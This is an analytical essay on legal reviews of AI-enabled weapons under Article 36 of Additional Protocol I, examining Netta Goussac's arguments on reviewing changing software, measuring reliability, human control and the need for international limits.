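# Netta Goussac on legal reviews of AI weapons and their limits

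## What must be reviewed, and when a changed system is new

A legal review is a state's own check on whether it can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Means are the equipment used to fight, and methods are the ways of using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions obliges the Protocol's parties to carry out these reviews. Much of the law that reviewers apply is international humanitarian law (IHL), which restricts how armed conflicts are fought. Its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require forces to attack only military targets, to avoid excessive civilian harm, and to take feasible care to reduce it.

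In April 2019 Netta Goussac, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), published the essay *Safety net or tangled web* on the organisation's Humanitarian Law and Policy blog. She argued that states must check the legality of AI weapons before using them. Machine learning, which builds software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand, makes that check hard to carry out. She also argued that national reviews cannot replace international limits on autonomy in weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

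Each of the terms in Article 36, including "new", is hard to apply to software, and Goussac made two claims about this problem. The first is that the duty can cover software outside the weapon itself. A decision-support system, which informs a human decision without applying force, needs a legal review if it forms part of a weapon system or part of the way in which a force uses that system. She reasons that nobody can judge a weapon in isolation from its use, so the review should cover whatever shapes that use. The second claim is that states may have to repeat their reviews more often because software is easier to modify than hardware. The extreme case is a system that keeps learning after activation, whose earlier review would, she wrote, "become invalid upon its deployment". Her claim about decision support has held up, and later writers have extended it, but her claim about learning systems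 is too strong as worded.

### Target lists as means of warfare

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, examines the question of decision support through three systems that Israel used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. His descriptions come from press investigations and Human Rights Watch. Lavender combines data about people and marks suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as potential bombing targets. Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. Where's Daddy? tracks a marked person to their home. People decide how to act on the software's output. With Lavender, analysts check whether the marked person is a lawful target, senior intelligence officers make the targeting decision, and the staff who plan the strike choose the time and the munition.

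Because of those human steps, Lavender is probably not a weapon. Buchan defines a weapon as an instrument that can carry out attacks, together with anything integral to it. He counts Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from spotting a rocket to intercepting it, whereas with Lavender a human analyst interrupts the chain.

"Means of warfare" is a looser category. Buchan adopts a definition under which it covers equipment that is no weapon in itself but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it. Nothing in that definition turns on who makes the final decision. Lavender and Gospel help operators find people and buildings to strike, so they are means of warfare and a party to Additional Protocol I would have to review them. Software that a ship or aircraft uses to navigate falls outside, as does software that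 maps terrain, because neither has a part in choosing what to attack. (Article 36 does not bind Israel, which never joined the Protocol and reviews new weapons without accepting a treaty duty to do so. The example shows how a party would have to classify such tools.)

The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. Buchan relies on commentators who would review any surveillance system that collects and processes information for targeting, and a terrain map can easily end up in a strike plan. The sensible reading of Article 36 is that review depends on a system's expected use. A mapping tool doesn't need review while it guides supply convoys, but it does once planners use it to estimate which houses a blast will reach.

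Buchan's route is also simpler than Goussac's. Goussac's wording ties the software to a weapon, but Lavender has no particular weapon. It produces names, and someone else chooses the bomb later. A reviewer following Goussac would have to treat the list as part of a method of warfare. Buchan reads Klaudia Klonowska's early study of the problem, *Article 36*, as also relying on the term "method". Klonowska proposed four criteria for deciding which technologies need review, the last of which is a contribution to critical offensive capabilities. On the ICRC's blog (2022), she complained that the diplomatic focus on weapons leaves decision aids without a suitable forum.

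Most states must review both weapons and means of warfare, so it hardly matters whether a piece of software is part of a weapon or a means of warfare. The distinction matters a great deal for the United States, which according to Buchan reviews only "weapons or weapons systems". A 1979 US Army regulation he quotes is narrower still, covering only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. Under such a rule, a military would review a bomb but could field software like Lavender, which proposes the targets, without any legal review of this kind.

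The Where's Daddy? system shows most clearly what would be lost by reviewing only the bomb. Because the system exists to find people at home, Buchan thinks its review would have to warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm. The review would also have to require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack, and make commanders consider waiting or using a less destructive munition. Reviewers who looked only at the bomb would have no reason to consider attacks on homes.

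### Reviewing by function

Goussac has since gone beyond her 2019 test. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (July 2026), she and the law professor Rain Liivoja describe AI as a set of techniques that militaries apply across many functions, including targeting, command and control, and intelligence. They conclude that a wider range of law is therefore relevant. Human rights law may apply where a force uses a system below the threshold of armed conflict, and the law on the use of force may apply where a system informs a decision to act in self-defence.

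Some of these uses fit none of the terms in Article 36. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), by the same two authors, gives the example of an AI-enabled vessel built for surveillance and not for inflicting harm. It warns that a narrow, legalistic reading of "weapon, means or method" could limit the value of legal reviews, and recommends an approach that Damian Copeland, a colonel and military lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, set out a year earlier.

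Copeland points out that a traditional review examines the weapon and presumes that its human operator will obey the rules on targeting. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, give the example of a heavy machine gun. When a soldier fires it, the reviewer need not consider the rules on telling civilians from combatants or on sparing an enemy who is out of the fight. If the same gun is mounted on a machine that defends itself autonomously, the reviewer must examine those rules in detail, because the machine now performs the tasks they govern.

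The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024) turns this into an extra step in the review. The reviewer picks out each function that targeting rules regulate, such as identifying a target, and determines which rules apply and what standard of compliance the state will demand. The reviewer then assesses the function's legal risk in the settings where the force expects to use it, and decides how much human control the function needs.

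Copeland uses the functional step to make a review deeper, while Goussac and Liivoja would use it to decide whether a review happens at all. In Copeland's version, a state still begins by asking whether the system is a weapon, means or method under its own national definition, so the functional step does not bring more systems under review. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state should assess software if international law regulates what it does. Lavender would then qualify because someone must distinguish fighters from civilians and the software does part of that work. No one would need to settle whether it is a means or a method.

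This approach is attractive, but it would cover much military software and so add greatly to reviewers' work. Goussac and Liivoja offer it as good practice. A state that declined to follow it would not breach Article 36 for that reason alone.

### When changed software counts as new

Goussac's strongest wording about learning systems applies to fewer systems than it may appear to. Developers can train a model and then freeze it, so that the model in the field is the one the reviewer saw. It may still fail in surroundings unlike its training data, but that is a problem of prediction. They can also retrain a model and reissue it, in which case the system changes in dated releases and a lawyer can review each new version. Or they can let the model keep learning in the field, where it changes without any release and perhaps differently in each copy.

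Only a model that learns in the field can change beyond what its review covered in the way Goussac described, and even then "invalid upon its deployment" is an overstatement. A reviewer who knows the limits of what the system can learn may be able to assess the whole permitted range in advance. The review stops being valid when the system leaves that range, which may happen well after deployment or never. By 2026 Goussac and Liivoja put the point more carefully. They observe that developers increasingly supply military AI as a service and update or retrain it while it is in use, and they ask when a modification makes a capability new enough to need another review.

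One answer is to keep reviewing the system throughout its life. Sanders and Copeland would let lawyers in the field assess small operational changes, building on the review done before the system entered service. Large changes, such as the introduction of machine learning, would go to the strategic level of government. Copeland's later scheme has three stages: an informative stage, in which lawyers tell the designers what the law requires; a determinative stage before use in conflict; and a governance stage for monitoring the weapon in service. Buchan lists Australia's official guide and a 2022 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders among the works that favour continuous review.

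Australia has gone furthest in writing this down. The guide, revised in 2024, extends the review of autonomous weapons from their inception to their in-service use, and Copeland reported that the military would try out the functional step over one to two years. Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), personnel must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on whether an Article 36 review is necessary and at what stage or stages, "as required throughout the technology life cycle". The policy therefore requires the department to keep asking whether a review is needed, but not to review every update in full.

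Buchan argues that the law does not require continuous review. In his view, an existing system becomes "new" only when it changes materially, which lawyers must judge case by case. For example, software that passively defends a state's own networks needs a review once someone modifies it to pursue an enemy into the enemy's networks. He adds that a state must also conduct a new review if its legal obligations change, even if the weapon stays the same. That could matter if states agree a treaty on autonomous weapons.

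In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano borrow a similar test for cyber weapons from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. Under that test, "significant changes" call for a new review, but minor changes that do not alter operational effects do not. They concede that the boundary is hard to draw and that repeated reviews may be necessary even during active hostilities.

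Buchan's reading fits the text better, since a duty to review what is "new" is hard to read as a duty to review everything all the time. But his test is difficult to apply in practice, because somebody has to notice that a change is material before the duty arises, and a model that learns in the field can change without anyone noticing. Monitoring during service would detect such changes, so a state could accept Buchan's reading and still need something like Copeland's governance stage to comply with the law.

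Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, so reviewing learned behaviour after the weapon has acted on it is too late. Periodic reviews in the field are therefore compatible with Article 36 only if each one covers the system's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next. How much a weapon may learn between reviews depends on the legal risk. It may learn to do its approved task more efficiently as long as the danger to civilians does not grow or change in kind, but learning beyond that needs a new review first. In practice, the software must constrain what the system can learn, and a system that nobody can constrain in this way could not rely on field reviews.

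### A duty that continues after fielding

Goussac and Liivoja find a stronger legal basis for later reviews outside Article 36, in Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. They read this as a duty of due diligence, which requires states to take reasonable steps to prevent violations. They argue that a state fails to take such a step if it fields military AI without checking whether the system can operate lawfully. The provision does not refer to a "new" weapon, means or method, and it does not stop applying once a system is fielded, so it suits software that falls between those categories or changes in service. It also binds states that are not party to Additional Protocol I, such as the United States and Israel.

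Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but he denies that it duplicates Article 36. On his reading, Article 36 applies earlier, when a state is still studying or developing a weapon, and requires a check against every rule of international law that binds the state. Common Article 1 requires a review only before adoption, and only for compliance with IHL.

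He does not apply it to changes made after fielding, but his reasoning seems to cover them. If a state must stop its forces from deploying an unlawful weapon, it is hard to see why that duty should end when an update makes a lawful weapon unlawful. His limit on subject matter is more of a problem for Goussac and Liivoja, who stress that military AI can raise issues under human rights law and the law on the use of force. A duty to ensure respect for IHL gives no basis for reviewing a system against either.

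### One drone, three changes

A manufacturer might lighten the airframe of a drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own using an image classifier, which is software that sorts what the camera sees into categories. In nearly the same example, Buchan says that a smaller, lighter drone that burns less fuel works as before and needs no new review. The US Army's rule gives the same result, since a modification by soldiers voids the earlier legal opinion only if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. Sanders and Copeland would consider the airframe only to the extent that it enables or restricts autonomous operation.

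That qualification could matter because a lighter drone may fly faster or shake more in the wind, which would give the classifier worse pictures. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed on stable ground but much less well at high speed on rough ground. If the new airframe has a similar effect, the risk to civilians has grown and the drone needs another review under every one of the tests.

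Now suppose the army wants the drone to attack supply trucks as well. This case is easy, because the change is material on Buchan's test, alters the intended use on the US Army's, and would presumably go to the higher level under life-cycle review. It also exceeds any limit set by legal risk, because civilians drive trucks but seldom tanks. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a barristers' blog that advertises advice to arms developers, adds that using an unmodified system against "a different class of target" can also reopen the legal questions. If the new targets were people, the reviewer would have to consider the rules protecting the wounded and those who surrender, which a review of a tank-hunting drone might barely have covered.

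Urgent retraining is the hard case. At a US symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers worked through a scenario in which the enemy put tyres on its tanks and a drone's sensors no longer recognised them. Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the discussion in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* and note that retraining updates may have to reach the field in hours. The drone still targets tanks, so on paper its intended use and anticipated effects have not changed, and the earlier US legal opinion might stand. McKee and Colclough leave open when retraining on new enemy tactics should require a new review.

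Buchan's test gives no clear answer either. The function is the same, but the developers have deliberately changed what the classifier recognises as a tank, and a model retrained to recognise tanks covered in tyres may begin to mistake farm machinery for tanks. The approach based on legal risk covers this possibility, because it would allow the update without a fresh review only if the danger to civilians has not increased. Common Article 1 also supports a review, since releasing a retrained model that nobody has checked for new mistakes is hard to describe as taking reasonable steps. It is better to treat such an update as material unless there is evidence that it is not.

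Under Sanders and Copeland's scheme, a field review would cover this, and McKee and Colclough suggest something similar. The US Army now sends new reviews to one office at headquarters, which they call a single point of failure. They would let unit lawyers do preliminary reviews, or have headquarters approve a base system and leave later modifications to lawyers in the theatre of war. A lawyer with a few hours to decide would still depend on whoever retrained the model for figures on how often it now mistakes a tractor for a tank.

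## Whether a reviewer can predict what an AI weapon will do

Goussac doubted that even a reviewer with plenty of time could get reliable figures of this kind. In her essay for the ICRC, she argued that a reviewer has to foresee the effects of using a weapon to decide whether that use would be unlawful. Reviewers do this by testing the weapon and understanding how it works. Machine learning makes both harder, so in her view a reviewer may be unable to reach a decision at all.

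Taken literally, that conclusion is too strong. Goussac describes uncertainty as the inability to predict "all the outcomes" of using a weapon, but no reviewer can predict them all for an artillery shell either, because nobody knows exactly where a given shell will land. Test firings show how widely shells scatter, though, and a reviewer can judge the gun on that. Buchan adds that a review covers a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Goussac herself accepts that some uncertainty may always remain and asks how much predictability a weapon needs. The issue is therefore whether anyone can measure an AI weapon's uncertainty as gunners measure scatter, and how much uncertainty the law allows.

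### Where the uncertainty comes from

A complex weapon that can choose how it does its task can behave in more ways than a reviewer can list. Its surroundings add to the uncertainty, because an autonomous weapon attacks in response to what its sensors detect, and Goussac argues that nobody can simulate a changing battlefield in advance. Training data also reflect assumptions about where a force will use the weapon and against whom. A classifier trained on pictures of tanks in open desert may do badly with tanks parked between houses.

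Opacity hides the causes of an AI system's mistakes, though it does not itself cause them. When a conventional fuse fails, engineers can usually trace the fault and correct it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, explains that developers cannot do the same when a test of a machine learning model turns up a wrong answer. They do not know where the calculation went wrong, so they cannot adjust the model's parameters to remove that one error.

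Goussac did not discuss enemies who deliberately cause mistakes, but Buchan does. His example is a school bus whose appearance has been altered so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Goussac and Liivoja now warn that a model trained on a manipulated dataset may also misclassify targets, in ways that testing under normal conditions would not reveal. Such tampering is a serious problem for any statistical approach, because random trials measure how often a weapon fails by accident, while an enemy looks for the rare input that makes it fail and uses it repeatedly.

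### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tank-hunting drone goes through 3,000 independent trials and never picks a wrong target. If its true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 0.1 percent. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16 percent. To show a rate below 0.01 percent with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

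That is strong evidence, but only about conditions like those in the trials. The trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 video frames from one flight do not count as 3,000 trials.

Suppose the drone misidentifies 0.5 percent of targets in clear weather and 8 percent in rain (invented figures). If a tenth of its missions take place in rain, its average error rate is 1.25 percent. If half of them do, the same drone averages 4.25 percent. A reviewer who allowed an average of 2 percent would pass the drone for a region where less than a fifth of missions take place in rain and reject it for a wetter one. Even the correct average could mislead a commander, because the rules on distinction and precautions apply to each attack, and the error rate for an attack in rain is 8 percent.

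Test data therefore have to represent the place of use, which is difficult for weapons. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of recommendations on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, calls for data from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment. It acknowledges that forces have few opportunities to collect data on military targets and that adversaries try to prevent it, so testers may have to add synthetic data. But synthetic data reflect their makers' assumptions, such as how rain affects a camera, and those assumptions may be what needs testing.

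Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, are more pessimistic. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and asked whether these suit agentic systems, software that plans and carries out tasks in several steps. Established methods assume, among other things, that testers can specify the system and that it stays stable. Agentic systems fit those assumptions poorly, so a system can satisfy the testing requirements even though nobody has good grounds to predict its behaviour in the field. The finding applies less strongly to an image classifier that has a single task and is not updated.

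### Approval with conditions

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can approve a weapon with limits on its use. Buchan's armed robotic vehicle could pass with a checklist telling commanders to use it only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather. If the technical experts cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan suggests stricter limits, such as purely defensive use. If no limit is good enough, the state cannot field the weapon.

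This is the best reply to the claim that uncertainty makes a decision impossible. Goussac partly anticipated it when she described legal reviews as a basis for operational constraints that counter the uncertainty. She and Liivoja now argue that a robust review must identify the conditions for lawful use instead of reaching a single verdict.

The reply works only if somebody in the field can tell whether the conditions hold. Speed is easy because software can cap it. Weather and ground are harder because they can change after launch. Suppose the reviewer approves the drone for clear weather only, in the region where half of all missions meet rain. If operators misjudge one rainy mission in ten and launch anyway, 50 out of every 100 planned missions go ahead in clear weather and 5 in rain. The average error rate is then about 1.2 percent, more than double the 0.5 percent the reviewer relied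 on.

More seriously, reviewers can write conditions only for problems they know about. If nobody tested the vehicle on farmers carrying long tools, the checklist will not cover them. It is safer to approve a weapon only for the conditions that testers covered and forbid its use in all others, though this may leave a force with a weapon it can seldom use. Richard and colleagues would have approvals account for the remaining uncertainty by defining when they expire and making someone responsible for it.

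### How many mistakes the law allows

Even a reviewer who knows an AI weapon's exact error rate has no clear threshold for approving it. Goussac called the minimum level of predictability and reliability a crucial question to which "IHL does not provide clear answers", and this is still true. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, note that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The certainty required also varies with the situation. A headquarters that attacks a planned target at a time of its choosing must verify it more thoroughly than a patrol returning fire in an ambush.

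The law judges commanders by what was reasonable given the information available to them, not by error rates, and that standard is hard to express as a percentage. As Sari and Evans explain, an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach, even if civilians die.

One option, raised by a reader in a comment on the ICRC's blog, is to require the weapon to do at least as well as a trained person. This standard is attractive, but applying it would require measuring how soldiers perform in the same conditions. It also doesn't account for scale, since every copy of a flawed model can make the same mistake.

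An error rate also means little unless the reviewer knows what is in the area. Imagine a drone that wrongly flags 1 percent of tractors as tanks. If it passes 1,000 tractors and 10 tanks, it will flag about 10 tractors and at most 10 tanks, so about half or more of its targets will be tractors. In an area with almost no tractors, the same drone would rarely flag one. A state should therefore set an error limit for each task and setting before testing begins, because afterwards it may be tempted to fit the limit to the results.

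### Reliability without an explanation

Goussac ends her essay by claiming that, unlike the physical parts of a weapon, AI systems function in ways that nobody knows. This needs qualifying, because developers know how they built and trained a model, though they often cannot explain why it gives a particular output for a particular input. She also considers it difficult, if not impossible, to assess a system's reliability without such an explanation, but the 3,000 trials provide that assessment for the conditions they cover. Similarly, doctors used general anaesthetics for generations based on their results, without fully understanding how they work.

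Buchan objects that even if a weapon has an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians, without a sound technical explanation its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". If luck means chance, a long enough series of trials would meet the objection. The objection is much stronger if luck means that the model succeeds for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise tanks by the churned mud around them because every tank in the trials stood in mud. It could pass all 3,000 trials and then attack an excavator on a muddy building site. More trials of the same kind would not expose this problem, but an explanation of how the classifier recognises tanks would.

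Measured reliability can be enough for a narrow task in conditions that testers have covered well. Outside those conditions, the reviewer needs some account of why the system works. Testers also need a right answer to score the system against. They have one when the software has to recognise a tank, because that is a matter of fact. But deciding whether expected civilian harm would be excessive takes judgement, and Sari and Evans stress that nobody can reduce it to a formula. A test could show how often the software agrees with a panel of officers, but not whether the panel was right.

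### Better questions and better tests

In the same ICRC blog series as Goussac's essay, Dustin Lewis, an international lawyer at Harvard, listed 16 elements for reviewers to consider. Several deal with problems that an average error rate would hide. One is "normative inversion", Lewis's term for software that in effect treats everyone as open to attack unless something shows otherwise, which reverses the legal presumption that people are civilians. Testers can check for this by giving the system ambiguous cases and recording its default. Lewis also suggests that reviewers ask whether the software uses proxies for legally relevant characteristics, since a program might treat being a man of military age as a sign of being a fighter.

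"Reconstructability" means that investigators can establish the system's inputs, how it processed them, its outputs and who was responsible, in enough detail for a court to examine the attack. This doesn't explain the model or help predict its first mistake, but it gives the next review evidence. The element most useful for conditional approval concerns thresholds, where reviewers would ask whether a force can define in advance when it must switch a system off or review it again.

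Lewis does not claim that the law requires any of these assessments, and the list sets no standard for passing them. Somebody still has to turn the law into requirements that engineers can test. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi argued in 2021, in an article also called *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, that this merges the technical and legal assessments. Verification and validation usually come before the legal review. If lawyers join only afterwards, they may find that the engineers tested whether the drone hits tanks but never recorded what else it hit.

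Goussac predicted that reviews would need new standards of testing, and governments have begun to develop policies and tools for them. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the outcome document of an international summit on responsible military AI, promotes robust testing and proposes including it in policy, doctrine and procurement. In November 2025 Britain's defence ministry launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes it as a standard platform for testing models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Those measurements are useful for a legal review, but none of them tests legality. Sari and Evans found a similar gap in the ministry's main directive on AI, which has almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions and three on legal ones. Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish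 what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols.

### What the developer knows

The company that built the system holds much of the evidence for a review. It chose the training data, set the threshold at which the software classifies something as a target, and ran the early tests. Goussac and Liivoja pointed out in their 2025 article for the Lieber Institute that a developer may hold extensive performance data that reviewers could use. They have since written that trade secrets, fear of liability, security classification, and a shortage of reviewers with the expertise to understand the data keep states from getting it.

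The way companies now develop military AI makes this worse. Sari and Evans describe start-ups that build products with private money and then offer them to armed forces. Article 36 does not apply to a company working independently of government, so the first legal review may come when the design is nearly finished and changes are expensive. A state also cannot assume that the company has checked the law itself. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) found that references to IHL are largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of firms including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing and Lockheed Martin. These firms may have legal expertise they do not advertise, but without evidence of it, states have little basis for trusting their assurances.

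Bruun and Goussac recommend contracts that oblige suppliers to disclose information relevant to IHL, together with independent testing by the state or a trusted third party. A state needs both because its own tests will rarely match the volume of the developer's data, and the developer's summary may leave out what matters most. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, and tests each one in 3,000 independent trials. The chance that at least one version has no failures is about 64 percent. If the company submits only that version's results, the reviewer will see a perfect record and have no way of knowing about the other 19.

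## Human control, and whether national reviews are enough

A reviewer needs a legal standard as well as the developer's data, and for Goussac the decisive standard is human control. In her essay for the ICRC, she reasons that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, so a weapon must leave those people able to make the judgments the rules require. If it doesn't, the reviewer may have to reject it or impose measures that restore enough control. A weapon beyond human control would be "unlawful by its very nature", and she expected a review to make that evident.

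### How much control the law requires

Hardly any state disputes her starting point. States discuss autonomous weapons in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus. The group provisionally agreed in its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), that IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

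The use of a weapon can be lawful even if nobody can stop it after launch. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but a commander can judge the target before firing. That judgment must still hold when the weapon strikes. Suppose a commander releases the tank-hunting drone over a valley that scouts have just found empty of civilians. The scouts' report is probably still true after the drone has searched for 20 minutes, but after three days families may have returned, and nobody will have weighed the danger to them. The December draft takes a similar approach to control. Its measures include limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, as well as a means of deactivating the weapon in time.

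States disagree about how much human control the law already requires. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said at a meeting in September 2026 that human control is important but that each state should choose its forms and methods. Austria's delegate said at the same meeting that humans must always remain in control. Commenting on the expert group's final report in a statement that the United Nations also transcribed, Turkey said that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control.

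Goussac noted that the ICRC was urging states to agree on the type and degree of human control. Until they do, each reviewer who applies her test has to decide how much control is enough. Two reviewers could both say they had required human control and still reach different decisions. One might approve the three-day drone because it cannot leave the valley, while the other might insist on an operator who watches its video feed.

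Her confidence that a review would expose an uncontrollable weapon is harder to defend, because she also thinks opacity may keep reviewers from foreseeing what an AI weapon will do. Reviewers can inspect a drone to see whether it can receive a recall order or has a limit on how far it flies. But commanders can also lose control because a weapon behaves in a way nobody foresaw, and reviewers who cannot predict its behaviour cannot rule that out. They might therefore not notice that a drone with an off switch and a map of its permitted area fails her test.

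One rule in the December draft would help because it bans the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. In its 2026 submission to the expert group, the ICRC treats this rule as an application of the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. If that is right, a reviewer who cannot foresee a weapon's effects well enough can refuse approval for those circumstances, and the state that wants the weapon then has to produce better evidence.

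### Humanity and public conscience

If existing IHL rules do not cover a weapon, Goussac says the reviewer should also consider whether it contravenes the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. These principles come from the Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference. Under the clause, they continue to protect people where treaties do not.

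Buchan disagrees with using the clause as a test. He accepts that a freestanding duty to comply with it would severely constrain weapons that target people autonomously, and he cites two dissenting judges in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons for that view. But he finds that state practice does not support such a duty. He cites, among other evidence, a 2015 US statement that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon". Buchan thinks the clause helps lawyers interpret the other rules of IHL.

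Goussac's wording leaves it unclear when her test would apply. General rules such as distinction govern every weapon, so if they count as coverage, no weapon is left uncovered. The test matters only if she means weapons that have no specific rule of their own, such as autonomous weapons. For example, a drone that hunts soldiers might identify them almost perfectly in trials, including those who surrender. Buchan's reviewer could use the clause to argue for a demanding reading of the rules that protect surrendering soldiers, but would have to approve the drone if it met that reading. Goussac's reviewer could still reject it because letting software choose whom to kill offends the public conscience.

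Buchan's reading is easier to apply, because a defence ministry lawyer has no obvious way to find out what the public conscience dictates, and lawyers in two ministries could reach opposite conclusions. Goussac and Liivoja have since described a more workable way to handle ethical objections. In their 2025 article for the Lieber Institute, they present the legal review as one source of advice among several. A finding that a weapon's normal use is unlawful should override any advice in its favour, but officials may still reject a lawful weapon for ethical or policy reasons.

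### Whether existing law is enough

Goussac claimed in 2019 that national reviews cannot replace internationally agreed limits on autonomy in the critical functions, the ICRC's term for selecting and attacking targets. She made the claim in a single sentence and hardly argued for it. The best support for it is that a ministry's ethical decision and its lawyers' view of how much control is enough bind only their own state.

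The best argument against Goussac is that existing law is already strict and that reviews can tailor it to each weapon better than a treaty could. Russia's delegate said in September 2026 that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. If so, a ban might outlaw a future weapon that would spare more civilians than a soldier does.

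A review can allow some uses of a weapon and not others. In an article Buchan quotes, Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders write that a reviewer may advise against using a mortar on targets among civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk. In the same way, a reviewer could approve an autonomous weapon for use against warships on the open sea but forbid it in a harbour. Liivoja has since concluded, with Goussac, that reviews are not enough on their own, so the article is better evidence that reviews are useful than that they are sufficient.

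The United States took a less absolute position than Russia at the September meeting. Its delegate wanted the expert group to work out in more detail how existing IHL rules apply to autonomous weapons and what measures states should take to comply. The delegate said this would almost certainly need a mandate of several years, and perhaps subgroups for particular legal and technical issues. The United States was arguing for clarifying the law before adding to it, but it also conceded part of Goussac's point. If states need years to agree on how the existing rules apply, reviewers are currently applying them without an agreed interpretation.

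The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) goes beyond clarification and proposes two additions to the group's text. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank seldom changes its role, but the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time. A weapon sent to attack the bus might strike after the soldiers had left and the bus had returned to civilian use.

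The ICRC presents these proposed limits as additions to existing IHL, so a reviewer who applies existing IHL would not arrive at either as a general rule. A reviewer could impose both on a particular weapon, and a cautious state could adopt them as policy. But that policy would not bind the state's enemies, and the state could abandon it in a war it was losing.

Austria is concerned about consistency. Its delegate warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law. A treaty would give reviewers in its member states the same text to apply. It would not remove the problem entirely, because states would still interpret the text themselves, and those that refused to join would not be bound by it.

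The modest version of Goussac's claim, that national reviews cannot produce a shared understanding of the law, is therefore hard to reject. Even the United States wants more work on such an understanding. Whether states also need new limits depends on whether a weapon can satisfy every existing rule and still be unacceptable. The ICRC believes that weapons that target people raise ethical as well as legal concerns, while Russia sees no need to add to the existing rules. A review cannot settle that disagreement, because reviewers apply the law as it stands.

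### From safety net to "essential but insufficient"

Goussac's later work supplies the argument that her essay left out. In March 2023 she took part in an expert meeting on reviews of autonomous weapons, and Buchan cites the report she co-wrote for the University of Queensland. Several participants wanted commanders and their legal advisers to know the conditions under which reviewers had approved a weapon, so that they could recognise when it needed another review and when ordinary legal advice was enough. Her 2024 report with Liivoja covers the data that industry could supply.

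In their 2025 article, based on a paper Goussac gave at a conference on cyber conflict in Tallinn, they write that national reviews do not have the same role or effect as international regulation, but will "inevitably" support whatever measures states adopt. They also note that some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons during the drafting of Additional Protocol I. The proposal found too little support, and Article 36 left the task to each state.

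By July 2026 Goussac and Liivoja had concluded that reviews are "essential but insufficient". They give two reasons why reviews are not enough. The first is that the technical problems of AI make reviews less effective, and better methods can reduce those problems but not eliminate them. The second, more fundamental reason is that a review only applies existing law. It creates no new obligations and does not lead states to interpret existing ones the same way. Reviews also can't be used to decide which uses of military AI should be off-limits or how much human involvement the law should require.

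The 2026 article makes a stronger argument than the 2019 essay, but its conclusion is less specific. The essay called for agreed limits on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. The article covers military AI in general and argues that states need common standards, without saying what those should be. Goussac and Liivoja also give reviews a role in developing these standards, because reviewers learn in practice how existing rules apply to particular technologies.

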